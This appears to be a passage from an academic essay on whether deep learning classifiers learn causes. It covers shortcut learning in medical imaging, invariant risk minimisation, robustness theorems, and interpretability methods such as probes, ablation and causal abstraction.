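The most direct reply to Pearl is *Approximate and Situated Causality in Deep Learning* (Vallverdú, 2020). Vallverdú thinks that deep learning finds connections between indirect factors that deserve to be called approximate causality. He also calls them "situated", because what counts as a cause depends on the purposes, methods and standards of the people who study it. Scientists have changed their idea of causation many times, and he suggests that they may never have found causes in the strict sense.

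Pearl criticises learning from data alone. Vallverdú answers that deep learning never relies on data alone, since people select the data, set the goals, choose the measure of success and judge the results. This is true and relevant, because Pearl's theorem applies only when nobody adds assumptions to the data. But most of these choices, such as which films to label or how to measure success, are not causal assumptions. People can add the missing causal knowledge when they interpret the results, but that knowledge then comes from them, and Pearl would agree that it is needed.

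Vallverdú also doubts that counterfactuals deserve the importance Pearl gives them. He says that they do not guarantee correct knowledge, and that they can be completely wrong about reality, since the same facts are compatible with different theories. He adds that they can hold back thinking by tying it to an established framework. He claims in the heading of this part of his article that deep learning already uses counterfactual approaches, but beneath it he mostly argues that counterfactuals are overrated.

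He is right that a counterfactual is only as good as the theory behind it. Pearl largely agrees, since his counterfactuals depend on a model that the data cannot fully determine. The objection affects only the top level of the ladder. Someone who rejected every statement about what would have happened to a particular patient would still need to know how many patients will die if a hospital changes its admission policy.

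Vallverdú is also sceptical of a proposal by the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou, who connects causation with relationships that stay the same across environments. Vallverdú objects that such stability could result from a mistaken framework. That is possible, but the objection counts against approximate causality at least as much as against Pearl, because a correlation from a single environment has even less support.

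His case study is epidemiology, where researchers often speak of "determinants" of disease and avoid the word "cause". He recalls that Ronald Fisher refused to accept that smoking causes lung cancer despite strong evidence, and concludes that the value of counterfactuals in such disputes is unclear. Fisher's stubbornness shows that evidence may fail to persuade an expert, but this is true of every kind of evidence.

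Vallverdú also quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who declined in 1965 to discuss the meaning of causation. For Hill, the decisive question in preventive medicine was whether changing some feature of the environment would change how often people fall ill. He thought it might be right to act before anyone knew how the change worked. That is a reason to do without Bunge's mechanisms for a time. But Hill's question is about an intervention, and Pearl says we cannot answer such questions from associations alone.

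## Whether accuracy shows that a classifier has learned causes

Beisbart left open the possibility that a network could succeed over so broad a range of cases that one could reasonably infer that it tracks laws or causes. But accuracy is little evidence that a classifier has learned causes if it could have passed the same tests by using shortcuts. Tests on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data have this weakness, as researchers found with chest X-rays. Tests under conditions unlike those in training are more demanding, though a classifier can pass many of them without having learned what causes what.

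### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional neural networks to find pneumonia on chest films and then tested them on films from other hospitals. They had 158,323 films from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the films had that label, than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). The networks reached these AUCs on films they had not seen in training:

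| Trained on films from | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues mixed the test films from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931. Within either hospital, it was only about as good as a network trained there alone. Its higher score on the mixed films came from comparisons between the hospitals. About 91% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the films without it came from the NIH. A randomly chosen pair of one sick and one healthy patient therefore has a 73% chance of combining a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. A model that only recognises the hospital ranks all these pairs correctly and can guess on the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, which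 gives it an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. To test whether the pneumonia networks used the same information, the researchers drew training samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how common pneumonia was at each while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the disease was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on new films from those two hospitals and worse on films from Indiana. When the rates were equal, it did about as well on the Indiana films as on new films from the two hospitals. Since only the disease rates differed between the samples, this is good evidence that the networks learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

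Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at their own hospital, but only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia, too few to measure small differences.

### Covid-19 detectors

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several research groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources, even in cropping, then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced such detectors using 408 positive X-rays collected from scientific articles and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. The networks were accurate on held-out X-rays from this dataset but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, where the positive and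 negative cases came from the same region, also did much worse on the other dataset.

Heat maps of the regions that most affected the predictions often highlighted the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. To test whether these mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between positive and negative films. A marker of the kind more common on positive films raised the predicted odds of Covid-19, and swapping markers changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The networks were also sensitive to the height of the patient's shoulders in the picture.

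The lungs did contain usable signs of disease. When the researchers trained another network to make negative films look positive, it made the lungs more opaque, as the real disease does, but it also altered the markers and the borders. Performance still dropped when the researchers counted only films on which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had normal-looking lungs.

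DeGrave and colleagues warn that good performance at a new hospital would not have shown that the detectors did not rely on shortcuts either. Networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If men were more likely than women to test positive in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut that also improved its accuracy at the new hospital.

### Equal scores from different classifiers

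In the mixed films from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the hospital helped to predict the label, so a classifier could not reach the best possible score without using it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that can arise even when the best score does not require a shortcut. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data.

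A small linear example shows how this happens. Suppose two input features x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training case, and the label y equals both. The model

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

fits perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. One solution uses only x₁ and another only x₂. For a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. Held-out cases from the same source cannot show which is right, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in those cases too. The solution that training finds may depend on the random numbers from which it started.

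D'Amour and colleagues studied working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and prediction from health records. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only details such as the random starting point, and then ran stress tests. Some of these tests compare accuracy between groups of people, some use data from changed conditions, and some alter a single input to see how the output changes. In every application, models that did equally well on ordinary test data differed on the stress tests.

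A researcher might find that an accurate classifier relies on a certain feature and conclude that the feature matters to the disease. But another training run could produce an equally accurate classifier that relies on something else. This possibility weakens the argument from accuracy even where no obvious shortcut exists.

### Newer medical models

The list of known shortcuts has grown to include the make of a scanner, the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious moles, and chest drains (*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, 2025). A drain is a sign that a doctor has already found and treated something, so a classifier that relies on it may miss the patients who still need a diagnosis.

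More recent models also seem to use shortcuts. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, tested several with software that adds a chosen finding, such as a lung mass, to a real chest film. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited films realistic. The researchers added one finding to films without any abnormality and compared the predictions before and after. In every model, this also changed the predictions for other findings. Ark+, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for use in many tasks), was the least prone to this, but adding a lung mass still moved a film up by 20 to 58 percentile points in its rankings for the other findings.

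The editing may account for part of this. An enlarged heart also appeared in at least 35% of the films to which the software was supposed to add something else, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in those films was often right. The editing is less likely to explain why adding fluid to the lungs changed the predictions for hernia.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on both real and edited films, which largely removed the shortcuts. For five of the six findings, its AUC at outside hospitals was 1% to 11% higher than that of a similar network trained only on real films. Yet Ark+, which had been trained on many more films, still did better on outside data. For pneumonia on Spanish films, its AUC was 0.877, against 0.675 for the retrained network. Apparently, a model can rely more on shortcuts than another and still be more accurate at a new hospital.

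Similar concerns apply to models that read microscope images of tissue. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that when 20 such models were tested on images from 34 medical centres, several grouped images more by centre than by biology. It adds that a model can contain information about the hospital without using it for the diagnosis. In one experiment, a researcher removed most of this information from the output of the model UNI. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnosis evidently depended little on what was removed.

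### Why direct causes should hold up

If accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence, one might look instead at accuracy under distribution shift. The case for doing so comes from Pearl's structural equations. Suppose the label is

Y ← f(X₁, …, Xₖ, U)

where the X's are all its direct causes and U is an independent background influence. An intervention on any variable other than Y leaves this equation alone. So P(y | x₁, …, xₖ) stays the same, however much the causes themselves or the rest of the system change. If sunlight and inherited risk were the only direct causes of skin cancer, a rule that predicts cancer from those two would still be correct in a sunnier country. More people there would have high exposure, but the risk at each level of exposure would be the same.

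This gives a guarantee about the worst case. Let Q stand for any distribution that interventions on the input features could produce, and let f* be the best predictor based on the direct causes. Then, for every other predictor h,

max_Q E_Q[loss(Y, f*(X))] ≤ max_Q E_Q[loss(Y, h(X))]

No predictor does better than f* under the most damaging intervention, provided that the inputs include all the direct causes of the label Y, that nothing unrecorded influences both them and Y, and that the equation for Y does not change. Another predictor can still do much better than f* when the intervention is mild.

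Usually nobody has a list of the direct causes. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and two colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019, a training method that uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It looks for a way Φ of turning the inputs into internal features, and a final classifier w that uses those features, such that w is the best possible choice in every environment at once:

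minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w′ ∘ Φ) over all w′, for every e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Solving this exactly is hard, so in practice the method adds a penalty to the loss when w is not the best choice in some environment.

Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels in two collections of blurry photographs. In both collections, 75% of the animals with a cow-like outline are cows. Of the animals standing on grass, 90% are cows in the first collection and 80% in the second. Ordinary training will rely heavily on the grass, because it is the better clue in both. But the probability that an animal on grass is a cow differs between the collections, so no single way of using the grass is best in both. The new method should therefore discard the grass and keep the outline, and its classifier would still work on photographs of camels in a meadow. If 90%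 of the animals on grass had been cows in both collections, the method would have had no basis for discarding the grass.

Two of the method's four inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, later compared it with other techniques on image datasets and found that neither it nor the others consistently beat ordinary training.

### When the inputs are effects of the label

The method looks for stable features, which need not be causes of the label. An animal's outline, for example, does not cause it to be a cow. In medicine, stable features often cannot be causes. Researchers call a prediction task anticausal when the inputs are effects of the label. Reading chest X-rays is anticausal because pneumonia produces the pale patch on the film. A predictor restricted to the causes of pneumonia could use almost nothing in the film.

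In such a task the process that stays the same runs from the label to the inputs, so the stable quantity is P(x | y), the chance of seeing a patch given the disease. The classifier needs P(y | x), and by Bayes' rule

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

which changes with how common the disease is. In the example of hospitals A and B, a patch appeared in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and since half the patients were sick, it meant an 80% chance of disease. In a screening programme where 5% are sick, the same patch means a chance of only 17%. The disease affects the lung just as before, but a classifier trained on the first group will give far too high a probability in the second. Someone who knows that only the disease rate has changed can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

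Other changes affect the symptoms directly. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer classifier whose inputs are two causes and two symptoms. If the classifier is used in a population with different skin tones, one symptom may look different while the other looks the same. A predictor that uses only the causes is stable, and so is one that also uses the unchanged symptom. The second will usually be more accurate, because symptoms carry a lot of information about who is already ill.

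One can also try to remove the unstable part of each symptom. The method in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (2020) estimates what the features would have been if only the direct effect of the disease had shaped them, and trains on those simulated values. In linear models, predictions were more stable across changed test sets when the method adjusted both the training and the test features. But one needs the causal diagram to know which part to remove.

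### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the theory on 16 real prediction tasks, including income, unemployment, voting, diabetes and deaths in hospital. The data for each task came from different groups or places, so they could train classifiers on some and test them on others. They used published research to sort the input features. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affected the label and it was hard to argue that the label affected the feature. A larger "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affected the label, or that might both affect it and be affected by it.

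The diabetes task had 25 features, and its test data came from people of a different race from those in the training data. Nastl and Hardt counted sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal. They put obesity in the larger set because it raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anticausal because diabetes makes them more likely.

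The main comparison used about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were the most accurate, both on familiar data and in the new setting, up to statistical error. Models that used only causal features did not lose less accuracy when the setting changed, and in seven tasks the loss was significantly smaller with all features. In the five tasks with anticausal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new setting. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods, which were applicable to eight tasks, never beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features.

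The causal models often had few features to use. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as causal. In seven of the tasks, the causal models mostly predicted the most common label for everyone. Such a model may lose little accuracy in a new setting, but only because it has learned almost nothing.

Nastl and Hardt say their findings are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They suggest a simple reason why using all the features works. If two settings contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the likeliest label for each kind of person is the same in both, then the best classifier in one is also the best in the other. They point out that causal relations can also vary between settings. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but helped much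 less in California.

The paper's most interesting suggestion for future tests is the pneumonia task with the asthma rule. The important change in that task is a hospital's decision to treat patients differently, which is a much larger disturbance than moving from one group of survey respondents to another.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), Machlanski, Riley and colleagues replied that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable. For income, these included place of birth and race, whose relationship with the label changed a great deal between settings. Many non-causal features were stable, so using them helped. Machlanski and colleagues think Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or lacked data on other variables that influence both the features and the label.

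This explains the result but does not help someone who wants to use causal features in practice. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research on each task, and most users would do no better. Machlanski and colleagues also object that nobody checked the causal features for stability before including them. But if researchers keep only the stable causal features, the test can no longer show whether causes are stable.

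Their simulation has a similar difficulty. They generate the label as

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r the non-causal ones. They train with s = 1 and test with s = 1 or s = −1. A model that uses only x loses when s stays the same and wins when its sign flips. But if this is a structural equation, r is a cause of y too. The simulation shows that unstable features become harmful when their relationship with the label reverses, which would be true whether or not they were causes.

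Other researchers also find that the size of the change is decisive. Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a dataset is a useful test of causal methods only if some correlations with the label reverse or become much weaker in the new setting. Kostin and colleagues studied linear models that can learn from a few labelled cases in the new setting. Suppose causal knowledge narrows the choice to N candidate predictors, and n labelled cases are available. If the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by at least the order of

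log N / n

then causal knowledge can help, given enough data from the old setting and some limits on how far the input features shift. If the difference is smaller, no method can reliably exploit it. In these models, large changes in the causal mechanisms produce large differences between the candidates, so this is where causal knowledge is most useful.

### A theorem about agents that adapt

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) seems to favour the opposite conclusion. It proves that any agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The agent can be an ordinary classifier. It receives observations, makes a decision, and is given a score, such as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Its regret δ is the amount by which its average score falls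 short of the best possible.

If δ is zero under all the shifts, one can work out from the agent's decisions the full causal diagram, and the probabilities, of every variable that affects the score. If δ is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the diagram may lack some weak causal links. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The decision does not change anything that determines the score. This is true of labelling a film, but not of choosing a treatment.
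- Some change in the world would change which decision is best.
- The agent does well under every "local" intervention, which changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions. This covers all the variables in the environment, including those the agent cannot see.
- The list of variables includes every common cause of the others, each variable has finitely many values, and the scoring rule is known.

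Even then there are exceptions, but they require coincidences so exact that they occur in a negligible share of possible environments. The agent may be told which shift has happened, which makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose exposure to a chemical gives 80% of people a disease, and we want to discover that figure from the agent's decisions alone. We tell the agent that, with probability p, someone has exposed the patient to the chemical, and that otherwise a perfect cure has removed any disease. It sees nothing else. The patient is sick with probability 0.8p, so an agent that wants to be right will answer "sick" only when

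0.8p > 1/2, that is, p > 0.625

If we raise p gradually and the answer changes at 0.625, the risk is 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8. A similar series of questions gives the risk for patients kept away from the chemical. Comparing the two risks shows how much the chemical changes the risk.

Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. The doctor cannot experiment there, so making good decisions at once requires knowing how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same for every possible treatment would need the same knowledge.

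This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, under which associations alone do not determine the effects of interventions. The agent's decisions under interventions contain more information than any set of associations. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn the causal model, and so cannot adapt this well, if its training data do not determine that model.

### Why the two results do not conflict

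Nastl and Hardt tested each model on one new group or place, where much probably stayed the same. The theorem requires success under interventions on every variable. A model can do well on one new group or place and still fall far short of that requirement, so the theorem does not imply that Nastl and Hardt's best models had learned any causes.

The two papers also compare different things. Nastl and Hardt restricted some models to inputs that cause the label. An agent with a causal model has no reason to use only those inputs. If it knows that diabetes raises blood pressure, it will use blood pressure to detect diabetes, and it will stop relying on that clue when it no longer holds, for instance after everyone has taken a drug that lowers blood pressure. The main example in Richens and Everitt's paper is itself an anticausal task, which means predicting a cause from its effects. So the success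 of models that used every feature is evidence against restricting inputs to causes, but it is weak evidence on whether causal knowledge is useful.

Richens and Everitt argue that one can always extract a causal model from a system that is capable and robust enough, in reply to the worry that systems such as AlphaFold give us competence without understanding. But it is hard to know whether a system is robust enough. To check directly, researchers would have to intervene on all the relevant variables and see how well the system does, and by then they would already have the experimental results from which to work out the causes themselves. The theorem is more useful in reverse, because it implies that a classifier without a good causal model must do badly under some intervention, even if it has passed every test so far.

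*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the approach with a similar argument about agents that can reach many different goals. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that covers agents whose decisions change their environment. This would include the choice of treatments, which the original theorem leaves out.

### When prediction can stand in for explanation

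Scientists often choose between statistical models by comparing how well they predict, even when they want to explain. Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, investigated when this is justified. They measured explanation by how accurately a model recovers the true effect of one variable on another, so they used simulated data in which they had set that effect.

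In the simulations, a treatment x may affect an outcome y, and there are four other variables. z₁ affects both x and y, so leaving it out biases the estimate of x's effect on y. Including z₂, which affects only y, makes the estimate more precise, while including z₃, which affects only x, makes it less precise. Including z₄, which is an effect of both x and y, biases the estimate.

The best model for estimating the effect of x therefore includes z₁ and z₂ but not the others. Scholz and Bürkner compared it with four alternatives, each of which wrongly included or omitted one variable. They generated 28,800 datasets of 100 observations each. They fitted models with all five choices of variables to each dataset, under different assumptions about the shape of the outcome's distribution and how the variables combine to affect it, for a total of 1,728,000 models.

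They then compared models that included the same variables but differed in these statistical assumptions. When the choice of variables gave an unbiased estimate, models that predicted new data better usually estimated the effect more accurately. For outcomes with only a lower limit, such as waiting times, this was true in 95% to 99% of datasets, depending on the conditions. For outcomes with both a lower and an upper limit, such as proportions, it was true in 63% to 94%. Models that predicted better were also better at detecting real effects, except where nearly all or nearly none of the models detected them.

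When the choice of variables was biased, better prediction did not reliably indicate better estimates of the effect, and in some conditions the models that predicted better gave worse estimates. When the true effect was zero, the models that predicted better were often more likely to show an effect, and in some conditions almost every model showed one.

Comparing models with different variables can be even more misleading, as a calculation with an effect of both x and y shows. Let

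y = x + e

z = x + y + u

where x, e and u are independent and e and u each have variance 1. A model that predicts y from x alone correctly gives x a coefficient of 1, and its average squared error is 1. Adding z reduces the error to 1/2, because z contains information about e. But the best prediction is now

ŷ = z / 2

and the coefficient of x has fallen to zero. Anyone who chose the model with the better predictions would conclude that x has no effect on y.

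Scholz and Bürkner simulated only fairly simple models with a few variables, and they are careful not to generalise too far. They leave open whether predictive performance is a good guide for choosing between unbiased models that include different variables. In a study of how a drug affects survival, their result would support using predictive performance to decide whether a curve fits the effect of age better than a straight line, but not to decide whether to include a blood test taken after treatment, which both the drug and the disease may have changed.

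## What a model's internal features can be shown to represent and to do

Accuracy concerns only a classifier's outputs, but researchers can also examine the activity inside it. Suppose they find an internal feature in a chest-film classifier that becomes active whenever a film shows an opacity. They might say that the classifier represents opacities. This could mean only that one could tell from the feature's activity alone whether a film shows an opacity. It could also mean that the classifier uses this activity to reach its label, or that the feature corresponds to a cause of the disease.

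Each of these claims needs its own test, though people often confuse them. To find out whether activity carries information about a property, researchers train a second, simpler model to predict the property from the activity. To find out whether the classifier uses the activity, they change it and see whether the output changes. Neither experiment involves any patients, so neither can show that the feature corresponds to a cause of their disease. Showing that requires an intervention in the world, such as a trial, or causal assumptions strong enough to replace one.

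A small invented classifier shows how the tests work. Its films come from hospitals A and B in the earlier example, where every film from hospital A carries a printed mark. Each film has 16 pixels, with the value 1 if light and 0 if dark. Pixel a is light if the film has the mark, pixels c₁ to c₄ are all light if the lung has an opacity, and pixel b is light if the patient has a pacemaker. The network has three internal units:

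h₁ = max(0, a)

h₂ = max(0, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ − 3)

h₃ = max(0, b)

It combines them into a score s and turns the score into a probability p of disease:

s = 4.4h₁ + 2.8h₂ + 0h₃ − 3.6

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In the earlier example, this gives the true share of sick patients for every combination of mark and opacity, from 0.97 for a film with both to 0.03 for a film with neither.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of the input from a network's internal activity. Researchers run many inputs through the network, record the activity, and note the property's value for each input. They then train the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest, leaving the network unchanged. In the small classifier, a probe would detect pacemakers perfectly, because h₃ is 1 exactly when the patient has a pacemaker. But h₃ has a weight of 0 in the score, so it never affects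 the label.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its three internal units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output is a copy of the second unit, and the other two do not affect it. Yet probes can read x + y from the first unit and z from the third without error, which wrongly suggests that the network first adds x and y and then adds z to the result.

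Correlated properties cause a further problem. A probe could predict the disease from h₁ alone with 90% accuracy, and it could also predict where patients live if hospital A serves one side of town. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when several properties are predictable from the same activity, a probe cannot show which of them the model uses. The results can also depend on how the researcher describes the property. In networks trained on the board game Othello, probes give different results depending on whether the researcher labels each piece by its colour or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

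A powerful probe may also compute the property itself. The 16 pixels of a film determine whether it shows an opacity, so a large enough probe could detect opacities from the pixels without using the network. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. When Geiger and colleagues did this in a study of language models, their probes for words such as "every" and "not" did about as well with random labels as with real ones, because there were few enough word pairs to memorise. High accuracy on the real labels therefore showed very little about the network.

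### Removing activity

Some philosophers, among them Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, regard neural networks as mechanisms, and one way to find out what a part of a mechanism does is to remove it. Researchers call this ablation. In practice they fix a unit's activity at a constant, often zero, and run the network again on the same inputs. For the 100 films in the hospital example, this gives:

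| Change to the network | Probability for a film with mark and opacity | Accuracy on all films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 90% |
| Pacemaker unit h₃ set to 0 | 0.97 | 90% |
| Opacity unit h₂ set to 0 | 0.69 | 90% |
| Mark unit h₁ set to 0 | 0.31 | 50% |
| Mark unit h₁ set to 0.5 | 0.80 | 80% |

Removing the pacemaker unit changes nothing, which shows that the classifier does not use it. The probe could not show this. Removing the opacity unit lowers the probability for every film with an opacity, so the classifier does use that unit. Accuracy stays at 90%, though, because the label follows the mark with or without the unit. An ablation study that measured only accuracy would therefore miss that the classifier uses it.

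The effect of removing the mark unit's activity depends on the value that replaces it. With the unit set to 0, the classifier treats every film as unmarked and labels every patient healthy. With the unit set to 0.5, its average over the films, the label follows the opacity and is right for 80 patients. Either result would be misleading as a measure of the mark's importance without a statement of which value replaced the unit's activity. A drawback of using 0.5 is that the unit never takes that value on a real film.

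Researchers once disagreed about whether single units matter at all. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) responds to ablation experiments suggesting that units highly selective for one class may even harm a network's performance. In its own experiments, which measured accuracy for specific classes, a unit's selectivity predicted its importance reasonably well.

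In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), David Bau and colleagues removed units from a 512-unit layer of a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The intact network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the four units that mattered most for ski resorts reduced this to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty reduced it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all the scenes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those twenty units and removing the other 492 reduced it to 2.1%.

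The experimenters chose the units using the training photographs and measured the effects on other photographs, so the results are good evidence that the network used particular units to recognise particular scenes. The results don't explain why ski resorts were built in the places photographed. Researchers have since moved on to studying patterns of activity across many units, partly because one unit often responds to several unrelated things.

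### Swapping activity between two inputs

Instead of replacing a unit's activity with a constant, researchers can replace it with the activity that the same unit has on another input. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. In the small classifier, it could go like this:

1. Run the network on a film with the mark, and record that h₁ is 1.
2. Run it on a film with neither mark nor opacity. All three units are 0, so the score is −3.6 and the probability of disease is 0.03.
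3. Run it on the unmarked film again, but overwrite h₁ with the recorded 1. The score is now 4.4 − 3.6 = 0.8, the probability is 0.69, and the label changes to "sick".
4. Repeat this with many other pairs of films.

A real film with the mark and no opacity also gets 0.69. If this agreement holds for all pairs, h₁ carries the information about the mark that the rest of the network uses, and nothing else that affects the output. If h₁ also responded to the brightness of the lung, for instance, some swaps would give a different number.

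The same procedure identifies the idle units in the adding network. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the output is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the unit that holds x + y has the value 9. If the network used that unit, putting the 9 into the calculation for 1, 2 and 3 would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6.

### When a network implements a simpler causal model

A neural network is a structural causal model in Pearl's sense, with one equation for each neuron. Anyone with the parameters can compute the effect of any intervention on it, but millions of equations do not help people understand what the network is doing. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out when a simpler causal model is a faithful summary of the network.

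Call the network L and the simpler model H. Researchers assign a separate group of neurons to each variable in H, with a rule for translating the activity of the group into a value of the variable. Some neurons may be left over. Let τ be the translation of the whole state of the network, and let ω(i) be the intervention on H that corresponds to an intervention i on the network. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every i that has such a counterpart,

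τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating to the simple model gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the simple model. In the small classifier, a model in which only the mark and the opacity affect the probability is a causal abstraction of the network. The mark corresponds to h₁, the opacity to h₂, and h₃ has no counterpart in the simple model.

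Geiger and colleagues give an example with four shapes in two pairs. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple causal model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair does, and an output that compares the two. They built a network by hand to work this way. Suppose the input is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". They then replace the network's activity for the first pair with its activity from an input that begins with a square and a triangle, and make the same swap in the simple model. The model now has two pairs that don't match, so its answer changes to "true", and so does the network's. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to swap both variables at once. A computer check confirmed that the network and the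 model agree on all of them.

Trained networks seldom match a simple model perfectly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the simple model give the same output. Millière and Buckner observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that work on large networks in practice aims for approximate abstraction.

Trained networks also tend to spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose a network receives two values, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two of its neurons encode them along axes tilted by 20 degrees. The neurons hold 0.94 and −0.34 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 0.34 and 0.94 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Neither neuron corresponds to x₁ alone, but rotating the axes back recovers both values exactly. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find such a rotation, and researchers can then swap activity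 along the rotated axes.

In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues applied swapping to two classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One was based on the language model BERT and got 88% of a difficult test right. The other, an older kind of network, got 46%. The BERT classifier partly matched a causal model that works out the answer phrase by phrase, but the older network did not. The partial match is better evidence of how the BERT classifier reached its answers than its accuracy is, since a classifier could in principle score 88% by some other method.

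### How much the mapping can do

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation between network and model to be a rotation, or even simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, when tested by swapping activity that real inputs produce. Passing the test then doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

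The theorem assumes that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that some state of each layer would produce each possible output. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order, and that it solves the task. Roughly, a complicated mapping can then identify the input from the activity, compute what the algorithm would do, and select a state that makes the network produce the same output. Researchers would therefore attribute to the network a computation that the mapping performs.

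Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on the Pythia language models. The models read a text in which one person gives something to another, and must predict the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm identifies the giver and outputs the other name. With complicated mappings, this algorithm perfectly matched the models' behaviour under swapping, even when the models' parameters were random and they could not do the task. On the matching-pairs task, a network with random parameters reached more than 80%.

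The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could find the mapping from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. The experiments are more troubling than the proof because Sutter and colleagues measured the match on inputs they had not used to train the mappings. But the experiments also show that restricting the mappings helps, since linear mappings, such as rotations, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained version of the largest model, which could do the task.

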